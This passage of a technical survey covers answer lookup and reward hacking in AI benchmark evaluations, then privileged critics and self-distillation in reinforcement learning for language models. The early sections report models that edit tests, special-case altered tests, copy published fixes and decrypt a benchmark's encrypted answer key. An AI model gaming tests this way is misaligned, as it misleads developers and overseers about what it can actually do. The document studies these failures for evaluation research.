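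Larger tasks have the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 and found 23 whose graders would accept a wrong solution. One such solution was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but it was just a lookup table of the 16 queries in the tests. The audit also confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 recorded attempts in another collection, SWE-smith. These figures measure how much graders miss. The share due to copying is unknown, since a fix can be wrong without being copied.

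*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects models that put passing the tests ahead of doing the task. It alters tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. The altered tests act as a wrong answer key, since a model can pass them only by ignoring the instructions. With one expected output changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter.

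Only some of these passes came from copying. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that detected the altered test and returned the output needed to pass it. Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which is tampering rather than copying. The models' overall cheating rates therefore don't show which model is most likely to copy an answer.

### Answers found during a web search

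An agent that can search the web may find the answers to its own test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this problem into levels of severity. At the mildest level, the search results include pages that name the benchmark. In more serious cases, the agent may find material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst case, a page contains both the question and the correct answer, which the agent only has to copy.

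Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on software tasks. In 57 per cent of them, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it took the fix from the project's history. According to a summary by gmagazine, the tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, and 63 per cent of the model's successes used a retrieved fix. The model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and the internet. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, 20.7 points.

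These figures show that the amount of copying can differ greatly from its effect on the score. Out of 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 Max solved about 87, and about 55 of those solutions used a retrieved fix. Without internet access it still solved 73, only 14 fewer. If those 73 include the roughly 32 tasks it had solved without retrieving a fix, it could also solve about 41 of the 55 without looking one up. It may have needed the internet for something legitimate, such as documentation, on some of the 14 tasks it lost. But it may also have solved some of the 73 by remembering a fix from its training data, which blocking internet access would not prevent.

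Anthropic found a much smaller effect on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had solved 11 problems in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

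An agent can also search for the answer key. The Decoder reports that in two of the 1,266 BrowseComp tasks, Opus 4.6 inferred that its question might come from a test. It worked through a list of known benchmarks until it identified the right one, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Two cases barely change the score, but they show that encryption may not protect an answer key if the means of decrypting it are also public.

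### Habit, opportunity and memory

A model may use an answer key because training taught it to look for one, or because it happens to find one. It may also have absorbed the answer before the test, which is called benchmark contamination. Removing the key from the environment helps distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | What happens when the key is gone | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habit learned in training | The model keeps looking for a key | Looking becomes more common as training goes on |
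| Opportunistic use | The model works on the task normally | Its behaviour depends on what is available and on the instructions |
| Benchmark contamination | The model still produces the stored answer | It knows details that it could not have worked out, or gives the old answer to an altered problem |

The clearest sign that looking for an answer key has become a habit would be a model searching for one that never existed. METR saw this on a task about programming contests, where agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as cheating because training might have instilled the behaviour, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read non-existent answers is cheating. The agents may also have misunderstood the task. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether training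 caused the behaviour, but probably only its developer has both versions.

Training can also teach a model to cheat mainly when the prompt mentions an opportunity. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models on prompts that included a sentence describing a loophole in the answer checker. The models exploited it in nearly every attempt, but almost stopped cheating when the sentence was deleted from the test prompts. A developer who tested them only on prompts without the sentence would have concluded that they had not learned to cheat. The loophole involved tampering with the checker rather than reading an answer key, but a habit of lookup could work in the same way.

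To detect contamination, researchers can withhold the information a model would need to solve the task. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models very little context and tested whether they could still locate the code that needed changing. The study presents its results as evidence that the benchmark's own tasks had leaked into training data, though familiarity with popular open-source projects might also help a model guess.

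A model may combine memory with lookup. Cursor notes that models can sometimes tell that a task comes from an old public repository, and the environment may contain further clues. In one task, based on a bug reported in 2019, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with a copy of the program newer than the fix. A model can infer from this that a published fix exists, and if it also remembers the project, it will know where to look. It might never have searched without that memory, so the drop in its score when web access is removed would not be evidence of opportunistic lookup alone. Opus 4.6 similarly needed some knowledge of AI benchmarks to identify the one it was taking.

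### Whether using an available answer is a fault

A model that finds an existing answer during a test and uses it may be doing what its users would want. An engineer who discovers that a project's maintainers have already fixed a bug would normally use their fix, because writing a new one would waste time and might introduce mistakes. Likewise, someone who asks a research assistant to find a fact online will usually be happy with a page that states it.

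Anthropic does not consider the BrowseComp case an alignment failure, according to The Decoder. That view is reasonable for an agent that comes across a leaked answer while searching, but less convincing for one that decrypts an answer key, because the encryption is a clear sign that the test's creators did not want test takers to read it.

Some apparent cheating results from unclear instructions. Zhong and colleagues tested several prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Under the loosest prompt, the model had to follow the specification and also pass all the tests. No honest solution could do both, so it seems harsh to call every pass cheating. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under another prompt that didn't require passing the tests. The strictest prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and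 the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

Strict wording helped less on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, where it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. The agents had to keep submitting solutions for a fixed number of turns, even if they recognised that the task was impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let them flag the task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of GPT-5's and o3's cheating therefore seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to give up.

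Misunderstanding can't explain every case. After o3 had planned to return the grader's stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. Explicit instructions did not reliably stop it either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt and 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 attempts per prompt, that is 16 compared with 19, a difference too small to show that the instruction made things worse, but the instruction clearly didn't help much.

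Even when the model is not at fault for looking up the answer, its score can mislead a company that wants new bugs fixed in private code, where there are no published fixes to find. Training also reinforces looking up answers whether or not the model had reason to think it was forbidden.

A model could remove much of the ambiguity by citing the source of its answer. A user who knows that a patch is the maintainers' own fix can decide whether that is good enough, and a tester can exclude it from the score. But rewards based only on the final answer do not encourage a model to cite its source, and in the experiment with ordinary mathematics problems, training made the model less likely to do so.

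## Giving the privileged information to the critic instead of the teacher

Privileged information can go to a critic instead of a teacher. The critic estimates partway through an attempt how well the attempt is likely to turn out. The policy then has no informed actions to imitate.

Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used such a critic in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) to train a robot's policy, or actor, in a simulator. The policy chose movements from camera images, while the critic predicted future reward from the simulator's full state, including the positions of objects. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so it can act using only camera images.

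### Why the critic can know the answer

Let h be the history, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far, and let R be the reward that an attempt earns. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

Used alone, this rule makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, even the mistakes, and it takes many attempts to distinguish the good actions from the bad ones. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, b, from the reward, R. The baseline is usually the critic's prediction, V, and the difference R − V is called the advantage. If an attempt earns 1, the action's advantage is 0.1 when the critic predicted 0.9, but 0.8 when it predicted 0.2.

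Now let the baseline depend on z. For any given h and z, its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,b(h,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\;=\;b(h,z)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\;=\;b(h,z)\,\nabla 1\;=\;0.$$

The baseline comes out of the sum because it is the same for every action, and what remains is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The calculation also assumes that π(a | h) is still the right probability for each action once we know z. In symbols, the condition is

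$$z\perp a_t\mid h_t .$$

Any z that was fixed before the attempt began, such as an answer key, automatically meets this condition, because the action comes from a policy that has never seen z. The imitation gap disappears under a similar condition on the teacher's action, but a teacher that has seen z usually violates it.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes this condition as sufficient but not necessary, while *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls it necessary. GRPO is a counterexample to the second claim. Its baseline is the group's average reward, which includes the reward of the attempt being evaluated. With eight attempts, this only shrinks every advantage to seven-eighths of what it would be if the baseline used the other seven, so the direction of the gradient doesn't change.

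The baseline's contribution averages to zero for each value of z separately. This guarantee is stronger than OPSD's, where the deviations cancel only across different solutions to a problem. Even if a problem appears repeatedly with the same solution, a critic that sees the solution doesn't push the policy towards it, though the reward can still teach the policy to remember an answer.

This result suggests a way to test Yang and colleagues' explanation of leakage, which is that deviations that average to zero still build up over many updates. A privileged critic's contribution also varies with z from one update to the next and averages to zero. If that were enough to cause leakage, policies trained with privileged critics should leak too. Counting how often these policies refer to solutions they haven't seen would show whether they do.

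Giving z to the critic can make the advantages less noisy, because an ideal critic with z predicts the reward at least as well as one without it. Training then needs fewer attempts to estimate the right direction for the update. A real critic provides this benefit only if it learns to use z.

### Learning to look behind the door

In the example with two doors and a price for looking, suppose the policy opens the left door with probability 0.4, opens the right door with probability 0.4, and looks with probability 0.2. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Looking earns 0.9, assuming the policy then opens the right door. The value of this policy is

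$$V=0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=0.58.$$

Looking has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32. Opening a door has an advantage of 0.42 if the prize is there and −0.58 if it isn't, or −0.08 on average. Training therefore makes looking more likely. An informed teacher never looks, so imitating it would make looking less likely.

In this case the critic gains nothing from z at the first step, because the policy favours neither door and its value is 0.58 wherever the prize is. Suppose instead that it opens the left door with probability 0.6 and the right door with probability 0.2. Its value is then 0.78 when the prize is on the left and 0.38 when it is on the right. A critic that knows where the prize is would give these advantages:

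| Action | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | +0.22 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Open the right door | −0.78 | +0.62 | −0.08 |
| Look | +0.12 | +0.52 | +0.32 |

The averages are the same as before, as the derivation requires, but the individual advantages are less noisy. Their mean square is 0.186, compared with 0.226 for a critic that always predicts 0.58.

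The critic can reinforce looking only when the policy looks. Random steps in the dark lava field were almost always fatal, so a better critic would have had few successes to learn from.

### Why the state alone is not enough

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, found a flaw in critics that see only the simulator's state. It matters in the many algorithms that don't wait for the final reward. These algorithms judge an action by the immediate reward, r, plus the change in the critic's prediction:

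$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}} .$$

Looking behind a door gives the agent information but doesn't move the prize. If the critic is given only the prize's location, its prediction is the same before and after the agent looks, so the two predictions cancel and looking scores −0.1, the penalty for looking. With the original policy of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a critic trained this way would settle on a value of 0.58, so opening a door without looking would score −0.08 on average. Looking would appear slightly worse than guessing, and training would discourage it.

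If the critic also receives the history as input, its prediction can depend on whether the agent has looked. It predicts 0.58 before the agent looks and 1 after, so looking gets the correct score, −0.1 + 1 − 0.58 = 0.32.

Baisero and Amato prove the general result. A state on its own usually has no well-defined value, because the agent can reach it at different times with different memories and then behave differently. Even where the value is well defined, it can be biased. If the critic sees both the history and the state, s, its values average to the right answer:

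$$V(h)=\mathbb E_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big].$$

The flaw would have done little harm in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. Baisero and Amato point out that each camera image showed the entire workspace, so the policy had almost the same information as the critic. A state-only critic is also safe when it serves only as a baseline and training uses the actual final reward, because the state still meets the independence condition.

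The comparison covered eight navigation tasks that required the agent to gather or remember information, with 20 runs per method. In a task called Heaven-Hell, the agent must choose between a good exit and a bad one at a fork, and it can first visit a priest to learn which is which. Only agents whose critic received both history and state learned to solve it. In the larger of the task's two versions, this critic gave a higher value at the fork if the agent had already visited the priest, while the state-only critic gave the same value either way. The state-only critic was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

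The policy gradient requires only the value of the history, so it may seem odd that the state helps at all. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state gives the critic a ready-made summary, so it doesn't have to work out the situation from a long record of observations. They argue that, in theory, any state that fits the history would work as well as the true one.

### Other privileged signals

A simulator's full state is often unavailable and may contain a lot of irrelevant detail. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proves that the critic can instead use any signal that depends on the current state, provided it also receives the history. The signal can even be the action that an informed expert would take, which creates an imitation gap when the student copies it but is harmless as an input to the critic.

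The proof shows that such signals don't bias the gradient, but not that they help. Ebi and colleagues built an artificial task with five features, in which the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The policy saw only the first two. The total reward earned over training was 106,000 with no privileged signal and 107,000 when the critic's extra input only repeated what the policy saw. It rose to 123,000 when the critic also saw the fourth and fifth features, and was 119,000 when it saw all five. These totals varied by about 16,000 to 18,000 between runs, so the difference between the last two may be chance. But in a memory game, a critic that saw the full state had trouble learning, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the many features that were probably irrelevant to the reward.

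They also propose a check to run before training. Developers can collect attempts by a random policy, remove from both the reward and the privileged signal whatever the history and action already predict, and test whether the remainders are related. If they are, the signal probably contains information the critic can use.

### Privileged critics for language models

According to Manvi and colleagues, a language model's critic has to identify what counts as correct and predict how the policy will continue. An answer key helps with the first task. They give their critic other attempts at the same problem, along with the reward for each, which helps with both tasks. The critic became more accurate as they gave it more attempts.

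SWEET-RL (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early relative of this approach, trains agents for multi-turn conversation tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that its privileged model scores whole turns and learns from pairs of attempts in which one earned more reward than the other. The scores determine which turns the policy learns to prefer. Privileged information therefore helps determine what the policy learns to do, so the guarantee for baselines doesn't apply to SWEET-RL.

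Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI applied the baseline method to a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They compared a privileged critic with an ordinary one in four settings, and in three of them also with the group average that GRPO uses. Two settings used a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, one with a single attempt per puzzle and the other with eight, and the privileged critic saw the correct answer. In the third, the model had to predict a program's output or find an input that would produce a given output, and the privileged critic saw three other attempts and their rewards. The fourth was Sudoku, played one cell at a time, and the privileged critic saw the completed grid.

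The privileged critic led to the highest reward in all four settings. The biggest improvement over an ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where a number can fit its row, column and box and still make the puzzle impossible to finish. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to detect this, while a privileged critic can compare the move with the solution. The smallest improvement was on the reasoning puzzles with eight attempts each, where z also improved the critic's predictions the least.

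The rewards in these results come from training, so they don't show how well the policies handled new kinds of problem, and each result averages only two or three runs. The program task also provides less evidence about answer keys than the other tasks, because its critic wasn't given one.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a deliberately small set of 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, and tested it on a separate competition, AIME 2025. When they gave the critic the reference answers, the training reward and the AIME score both rose faster, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined.

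With about 40,300 problems, the same model learned faster and did better on AIME when its critic saw the answers. Showing the critic official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had them. On a writing task that a judge model graded against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest the task may have been too easy.

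Their explanation for the benefit resembles Baisero and Amato's idea of a ready-made summary. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so a perfect critic would not need the answer key, but a real critic has limited ability, and the key lets it judge an attempt without first solving the problem.

The early peak on the small dataset doesn't contradict the theory, because the unbiased gradient is the gradient of the training reward. Over 1,500 rounds of 1,024 attempts, the model tried each of the 1,460 problems about a thousand times. If it can raise its reward by overfitting to those problems, a better critic will help it do so sooner.

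### Using z to weight each token

RLSD, the method that Yang and colleagues propose in place of OPSD, lies between a critic and a teacher. It starts with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, A. A copy of the model that sees the correct answer then computes how likely each token would have been, and RLSD forms the weight

$$w_n=\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_n\mid x,z,y_{<n})}{\pi(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}\right)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)} .$$

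Tokens that the informed copy gives a higher probability get extra credit in a successful attempt and less blame in a failed one. The method limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2 and, at the start of training, averages it with 1, so a token's credit is between 0.9 and 1.1 times A. The reward always determines the sign of that credit.

On the five image-reasoning benchmarks Yang and colleagues used, RLSD averaged 56.18 per cent, compared with 53.86 for GRPO and 52.49 for OPSD. The comparison with GRPO is fairly well controlled, but the one with OPSD is less so, because the OPSD teacher saw full worked solutions while RLSD used only final answers, and OPSD trained with a learning rate ten times as high.

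In *CEPO*, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between RLSD and GRPO on two smaller models from the same family, after 50 steps of training on geometry problems. On the 2-billion-parameter model, RLSD scored 40.05 and GRPO scored 41.17. On the 4-billion-parameter model, RLSD scored 58.51 and GRPO scored 57.43. The standard errors were 0.8 to 0.9, so neither difference is convincing.

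The two-door example shows how the three uses of z differ. The table gives the average change in the policy's score for each action, starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The values hold if the informed copy in RLSD, like the teacher, always opens the right door. Only the signs of the changes are comparable between distillation and the other two methods.

| How training uses z | Change for looking | Change for each door |
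|---|---|---|
| As a baseline (privileged critic) | +0.064 | −0.032 |
| As a weight (RLSD, early settings) | +0.060 | −0.030 |
| As a target (distillation) | −0.200 | +0.100 |

RLSD still teaches the policy to look, but slightly more slowly, because the informed copy never looks and so reduces the credit for looking. The limits on w keep this reduction small. Without them, the weight for looking would be zero, and averaging it with 1 would halve that step's credit at the start of training.

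### Is RLSD immune to leakage?

Yang and colleagues claim to prove that RLSD cannot leak. They argue that z never reverses the sign of a token's update, that the policy learns only from tokens it wrote, and that w stays within narrow limits. All of this is correct, but z could still influence what the policy learns to write.

Suppose half of the attempts at a problem succeed, with an advantage of 1, and half fail, with an advantage of −1. Suppose also that the phrase "the given answer" appears equally often in both groups. GRPO reinforces the phrase in successes and discourages it in failures by the same amount, so on average nothing changes. The informed copy has an answer in its prompt and finds the phrase more likely than the student does. If w reaches its limits, RLSD's average push is

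$$\tfrac12(1.1)-\tfrac12(0.9)=+0.1 .$$

The phrase becomes more common even though it is unrelated to success, because the informed copy determines the sign of the average update while the reward sets only the sign of each individual one.

This can't happen with a baseline, because a baseline is the same for every action the policy might have taken. RLSD's weight depends on both z and the token the policy sampled, so it can't be factored out of the sum in the derivation, and its effect doesn't average to zero.

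Yang and colleagues' own results also give reason for doubt. They acknowledge that w is mathematically the same ratio that appears in OPSD's gradient, but argue that RLSD is safe because it treats the ratio as a fixed number and applies it only to the token the student wrote. However, OPSD also treats its teacher as fixed during each update, and the variant of OPSD restricted to the student's most likely token still leaked, even though the ratio acted on one token at a time.

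In practice RLSD may leak very little. The weights are small and decay to zero by step 50 of 200, after which the method is ordinary GRPO. The informed copy is given a final answer, so it has no worked solution to copy from, and RLSD can't reinforce a phrase that the student never writes. But none of this rules out leakage, and Yang and colleagues report leakage counts only for OPSD and its variants. A better test than the proof would be to count references to an unseen answer in a run that keeps the weights on throughout.

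Heakl and colleagues make the same structural claim for CEPO, but their method has a better defence against phrases of this kind. It compares a copy of the model that has the correct answer in its prompt with one that has a wrong answer from a failed attempt. Since both prompts contain an answer, both copies should assign about the same probability to "the given answer", and the weight should stay near 1. The weight can still move away from 1 for words that depend on the particular answer. CEPO averaged 43.43 and 60.56 on the two models, the best scores in the comparison, though it also used a learning rate five times that of the other methods.

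### What a critic costs and what it cannot use

A critic for a language model is usually another language model of similar size, which has to train alongside the policy. For Sudoku, Venkatraman and colleagues used four machines with eight processors each when the baseline was a group average, and six when it was a critic. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but the group average might have closed some of the gap if it had also had the extra machines. But a critic can work with one attempt per problem. With the same total number of attempts, Qi and colleagues matched or beat a group method that used 16 attempts per problem.

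Critics can also make training unstable. In Qi and colleagues' small test, an ordinary critic sometimes predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and the policy's reward became erratic until they built that range into the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues reduce the risk by mixing the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other attempts in the group. They start with the group average alone and give the critic more weight as its predictions improve. They set the weights using earlier batches, because using the current batch would let an attempt's own reward affect its baseline.

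Many algorithms reduce noise by replacing part of the final reward with the critic's later predictions. This weakens the guarantee, because errors in those predictions bias the policy. A little replacement can still help. When Venkatraman and colleagues reduced the weight of the final reward at the first token of a maximum-length answer to about 40 per cent, both ordinary and privileged critics produced better policies on the reasoning puzzles.

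Training with an unbiased gradient also reinforces behavior that exploits flaws in the reward. If a model can find the answer key in its working folder, copying it earns full reward, and giving the critic the same key does not discourage copying.

The independence condition also rules out some of the most useful information, such as an error message or a critique of the finished answer, because these depend on what the policy wrote. If the critic's input showed that the agent had looked behind the door, the critic would predict 0.9, and looking would have an advantage of zero. In an extreme case, Manvi and colleagues gave a critic the complete attempt and its reward. The critic learned to repeat the reward, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

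The critic can use feedback from an earlier turn once it is part of the history, but it can't use feedback that comes after an action to judge that action. Self-distillation doesn't have this restriction. SDPO gives its teacher error messages about the attempt being corrected, with the drawback that the student may not be able to reproduce what the teacher does with them.

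## Making the teacher's signal one the student can use

A critic gives the policy one number per step, while an informed teacher can show which token the policy should have written. Several methods therefore keep the teacher but try to limit its signal to what a student without z can use. The earliest of these methods come from robotics.

### Imitating the teacher only in some situations

Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR, short for Adaptive Insubordination, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning and sets the balance separately in each situation. An auxiliary policy trains by imitation alone and sees only what the student sees, so it learns the averaged teacher. Where the teacher's choice differs from the auxiliary policy's, the teacher is probably using something the student can't see. The weight on imitation in state s is

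$$w(s)=\exp\!\big(-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(\cdot\mid o))\big),$$

where c is a constant, and reinforcement learning gets the remaining 1 − w. In the game with two doors and a price for looking, the teacher gives probability 1 to a door that the auxiliary policy gives 1/2. With c = 4, imitation gets a weight of 1/16, and the reward, which favours looking, gets the rest.

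In the four-door problem, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible without z. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation alone −0.59, and other mixtures of the two fell in between. Starting with imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning does badly because the student first learns to open the free doors. It then has to unlearn this and find the code for the locked door by chance.

The method also helped in more realistic tasks. In a simulator built from real buildings, agents trained with ADVISOR reached a given point in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 79 per cent for reinforcement learning and 78 per cent for a fixed mixture. When the task was to find a type of object, agents learned faster with ADVISOR, but their final success rate was slightly lower, at 29.9 per cent compared with 31.6 per cent for reinforcement learning.

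The weight encourages the student to guess when one guess is usually right. Suppose the prize is behind the left door 80 per cent of the time. The auxiliary policy then opens the left door with probability 0.8. At c = 4, imitation gets a weight of 0.41 when the prize is on the left and 0.002 when it is on the right. The student therefore imitates the teacher mostly in episodes where guessing left would have worked. Weihs and colleagues describe alternatives that would reduce this bias by measuring the disagreement over all the states that look the same to the student.

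ADVISOR treats the teacher as fixed. Weihs and colleagues mention concurrent work by Warrington and colleagues, who train the teacher with the student so that the teacher adapts to the student. In the two-door game, a well-adapted teacher would look first, even though it already knows where the prize is.

### Instructing the teacher to hold back

With language models, we can prompt one to be a teacher of this kind. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) does this with a method called LEAP. The student attempts a task, and GPT-4o reviews the failed attempts with access to hidden facts, such as where the objects in a household task are, and writes better actions, with reasons, for the steps that need correcting. The student learns to produce these corrections from its own history alone, and the cycle repeats.

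GPT-4o is prompted to use the hidden facts without revealing them. In one attempt, the student ran out of time searching drawers for a phone that was on a desk. The correction was to search the desks first, because phones are often found there. The student can learn that rule without being given the phone's location, and can use it in other houses.

Choudhury and Sodhi prove that after N rounds at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

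$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\ \ge\ \frac{J(\pi_T)}{T}-H\,(\varepsilon+\gamma_N).$$

J is the total reward over T steps, H measures how much reward the student loses in recovering from its mistakes, and γ_N is a learning error that shrinks as N grows. The important term is ε, the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best policy without z. In the two-door game, the informed teacher opens a door at once, while the best policy without z looks first, so their distance at the first step is 2, the largest possible. A teacher that looks first gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, but its distance is 0, so it gives the better bound.

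| Benchmark | Student | Before LEAP | After LEAP | GPT-4o without the hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop, online shopping | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode, Bash commands | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

The GPT-4o that the students outperformed didn't have the hidden facts, so the comparison doesn't show that they surpassed the informed teacher. In ALFWorld, the hidden facts mattered more than the teacher's ability. Llama 3 8B also reached 91.8 per cent after two rounds when it acted as its own informed teacher.

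Choudhury and Sodhi also wrote five teacher prompts, each allowing more use of the hidden facts than the last, and ran one round of LEAP with each. The student's success rate started at 65.7 per cent. It rose to 73.1 per cent with the most cautious teacher and 91 per cent with the middle one, but fell to 5.2 per cent with the least cautious, whose reasons stated the hidden facts outright. That student had learned to assert things it couldn't know, and presumably acted on them.

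### Softening the target

In OPSD the teacher only scores the student's text, so it has no reasons to censor. The 2026 methods change the probabilities that the student imitates. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two teachers, both copies of the student's model. One sees the full solution, and the other sees the first half of the reasoning without the final answer. The method, AR-OPD, starts from the half-informed teacher and adds a scaled correction towards the fully informed one:

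$$\log q(v)=\log\pi_{\text{half}}(v)+\lambda\big[\log\pi_{\text{full}}(v)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(v)\big]-C.$$

C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target matches the half-informed teacher when λ is 0 and the fully informed one when λ is 1. Suppose that, near the end of an answer, the half-informed teacher gives the correct number a probability of 0.3 and the fully informed one gives it 0.99. At the default λ of 0.6, the target is 0.92. If the half-informed teacher had given only 0.01, the target would still be 0.71, so the correction reduces the full solution's influence but doesn't remove it.

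On seven tests in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 58.2 before training, 65.2 after training with the half-informed teacher, 67.9 with the fully informed one and 70.3 with AR-OPD. AR-OPD's lead over the fully informed teacher, 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded averages, is slightly overstated because its two mathematics scores match different values of λ. Using one value for both would reduce the lead to about two points.

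Zhang also counted shortcuts, such as appeals to a reference solution that the student hadn't seen. At the last checkpoint there were 18 with AR-OPD and 23 with the fully informed teacher, a reduction of 21.7 per cent. Averaged over all 21 checkpoints, the counts were 7.5 and 13.0, a larger relative reduction. But both final counts are well above their averages, so AR-OPD seems to have slowed leakage without stopping it.

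DemoPSD, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, propose, mixes the teacher with the student itself:

$$q(v)\ \propto\ \pi_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi(v)^{\alpha}.$$

The value of α rises with how much the teacher and student disagree at that token, on the theory that strong disagreement shows the influence of z. But α never exceeds 0.15, so if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the target is still 0.82.

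Li and colleagues prove that this reduces leakage, but they define leakage as the squared size of the teacher's privileged shift, which the method multiplies by (1 − α)². With α capped at 0.15, the reduction can't exceed 28 per cent. The proof also doesn't distinguish advice the student can't use from advice that corrects a mistake, since both cause disagreement.

The results are more encouraging than the proof. After training on science questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 65.1 per cent with DemoPSD, 63.4 with SDPO and 60.5 with GRPO. Some of DemoPSD's small lead over SDPO depends on tuning, because the researchers chose separately for each subject how sharply α responds to disagreement. The lead was larger on harder questions from another benchmark, where DemoPSD averaged 54.4 and SDPO 46.5. On the chemistry questions in that benchmark, SDPO's accuracy fell from 40.5 to 28.6 during training,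 while DemoPSD finished at 41.8.

Purified OPSD instead subtracts what the teacher would predict given only the answer. This should largely cancel out phrases that any answer in the prompt would encourage, leaving the effect of the worked steps.

Another approach is to keep the teacher's distribution but favour its better answers. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, show that the best policy under a reward r and a penalty of strength β for leaving the teacher is

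$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_T(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely under the teacher, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, then at β = 0.5 the new target makes the rewarded answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. But the practical method doesn't measure the reward r. It treats every answer from the informed teacher as better than the student's answer to the same problem. Even when both are correct, training favours whatever distinguishes the teacher's text, which could include references to z.

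### Training teacher and student together

Warrington and colleagues' idea of adapting the teacher has a counterpart for language models in π-Distill. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, designed it for learning from a stronger model whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. The record of those actions is z. One set of weights serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher writes the attempts. The two objectives are

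$$J_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}[R(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi),$$

$$J_{\text{student}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}R(y)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi).$$

One objective trains the teacher to earn reward while staying close to the student. The other trains the student on the teacher's attempts, reinforcing the successful ones. Training can use either objective or a mixture of both.

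The penalty in the first objective can preserve a student's good habits but can't create them. In the two-door game, suppose the student looks 98 per cent of the time and opens each door directly 1 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the best teacher looks about 36 times as often as it goes straight to the correct door. If the student looks only 20 per cent of the time and opens each door directly 40 per cent of the time, the best teacher goes straight to the correct door about five times as often as it looks.

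The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates on two benchmarks, one on planning trips and one on retail customer service.

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
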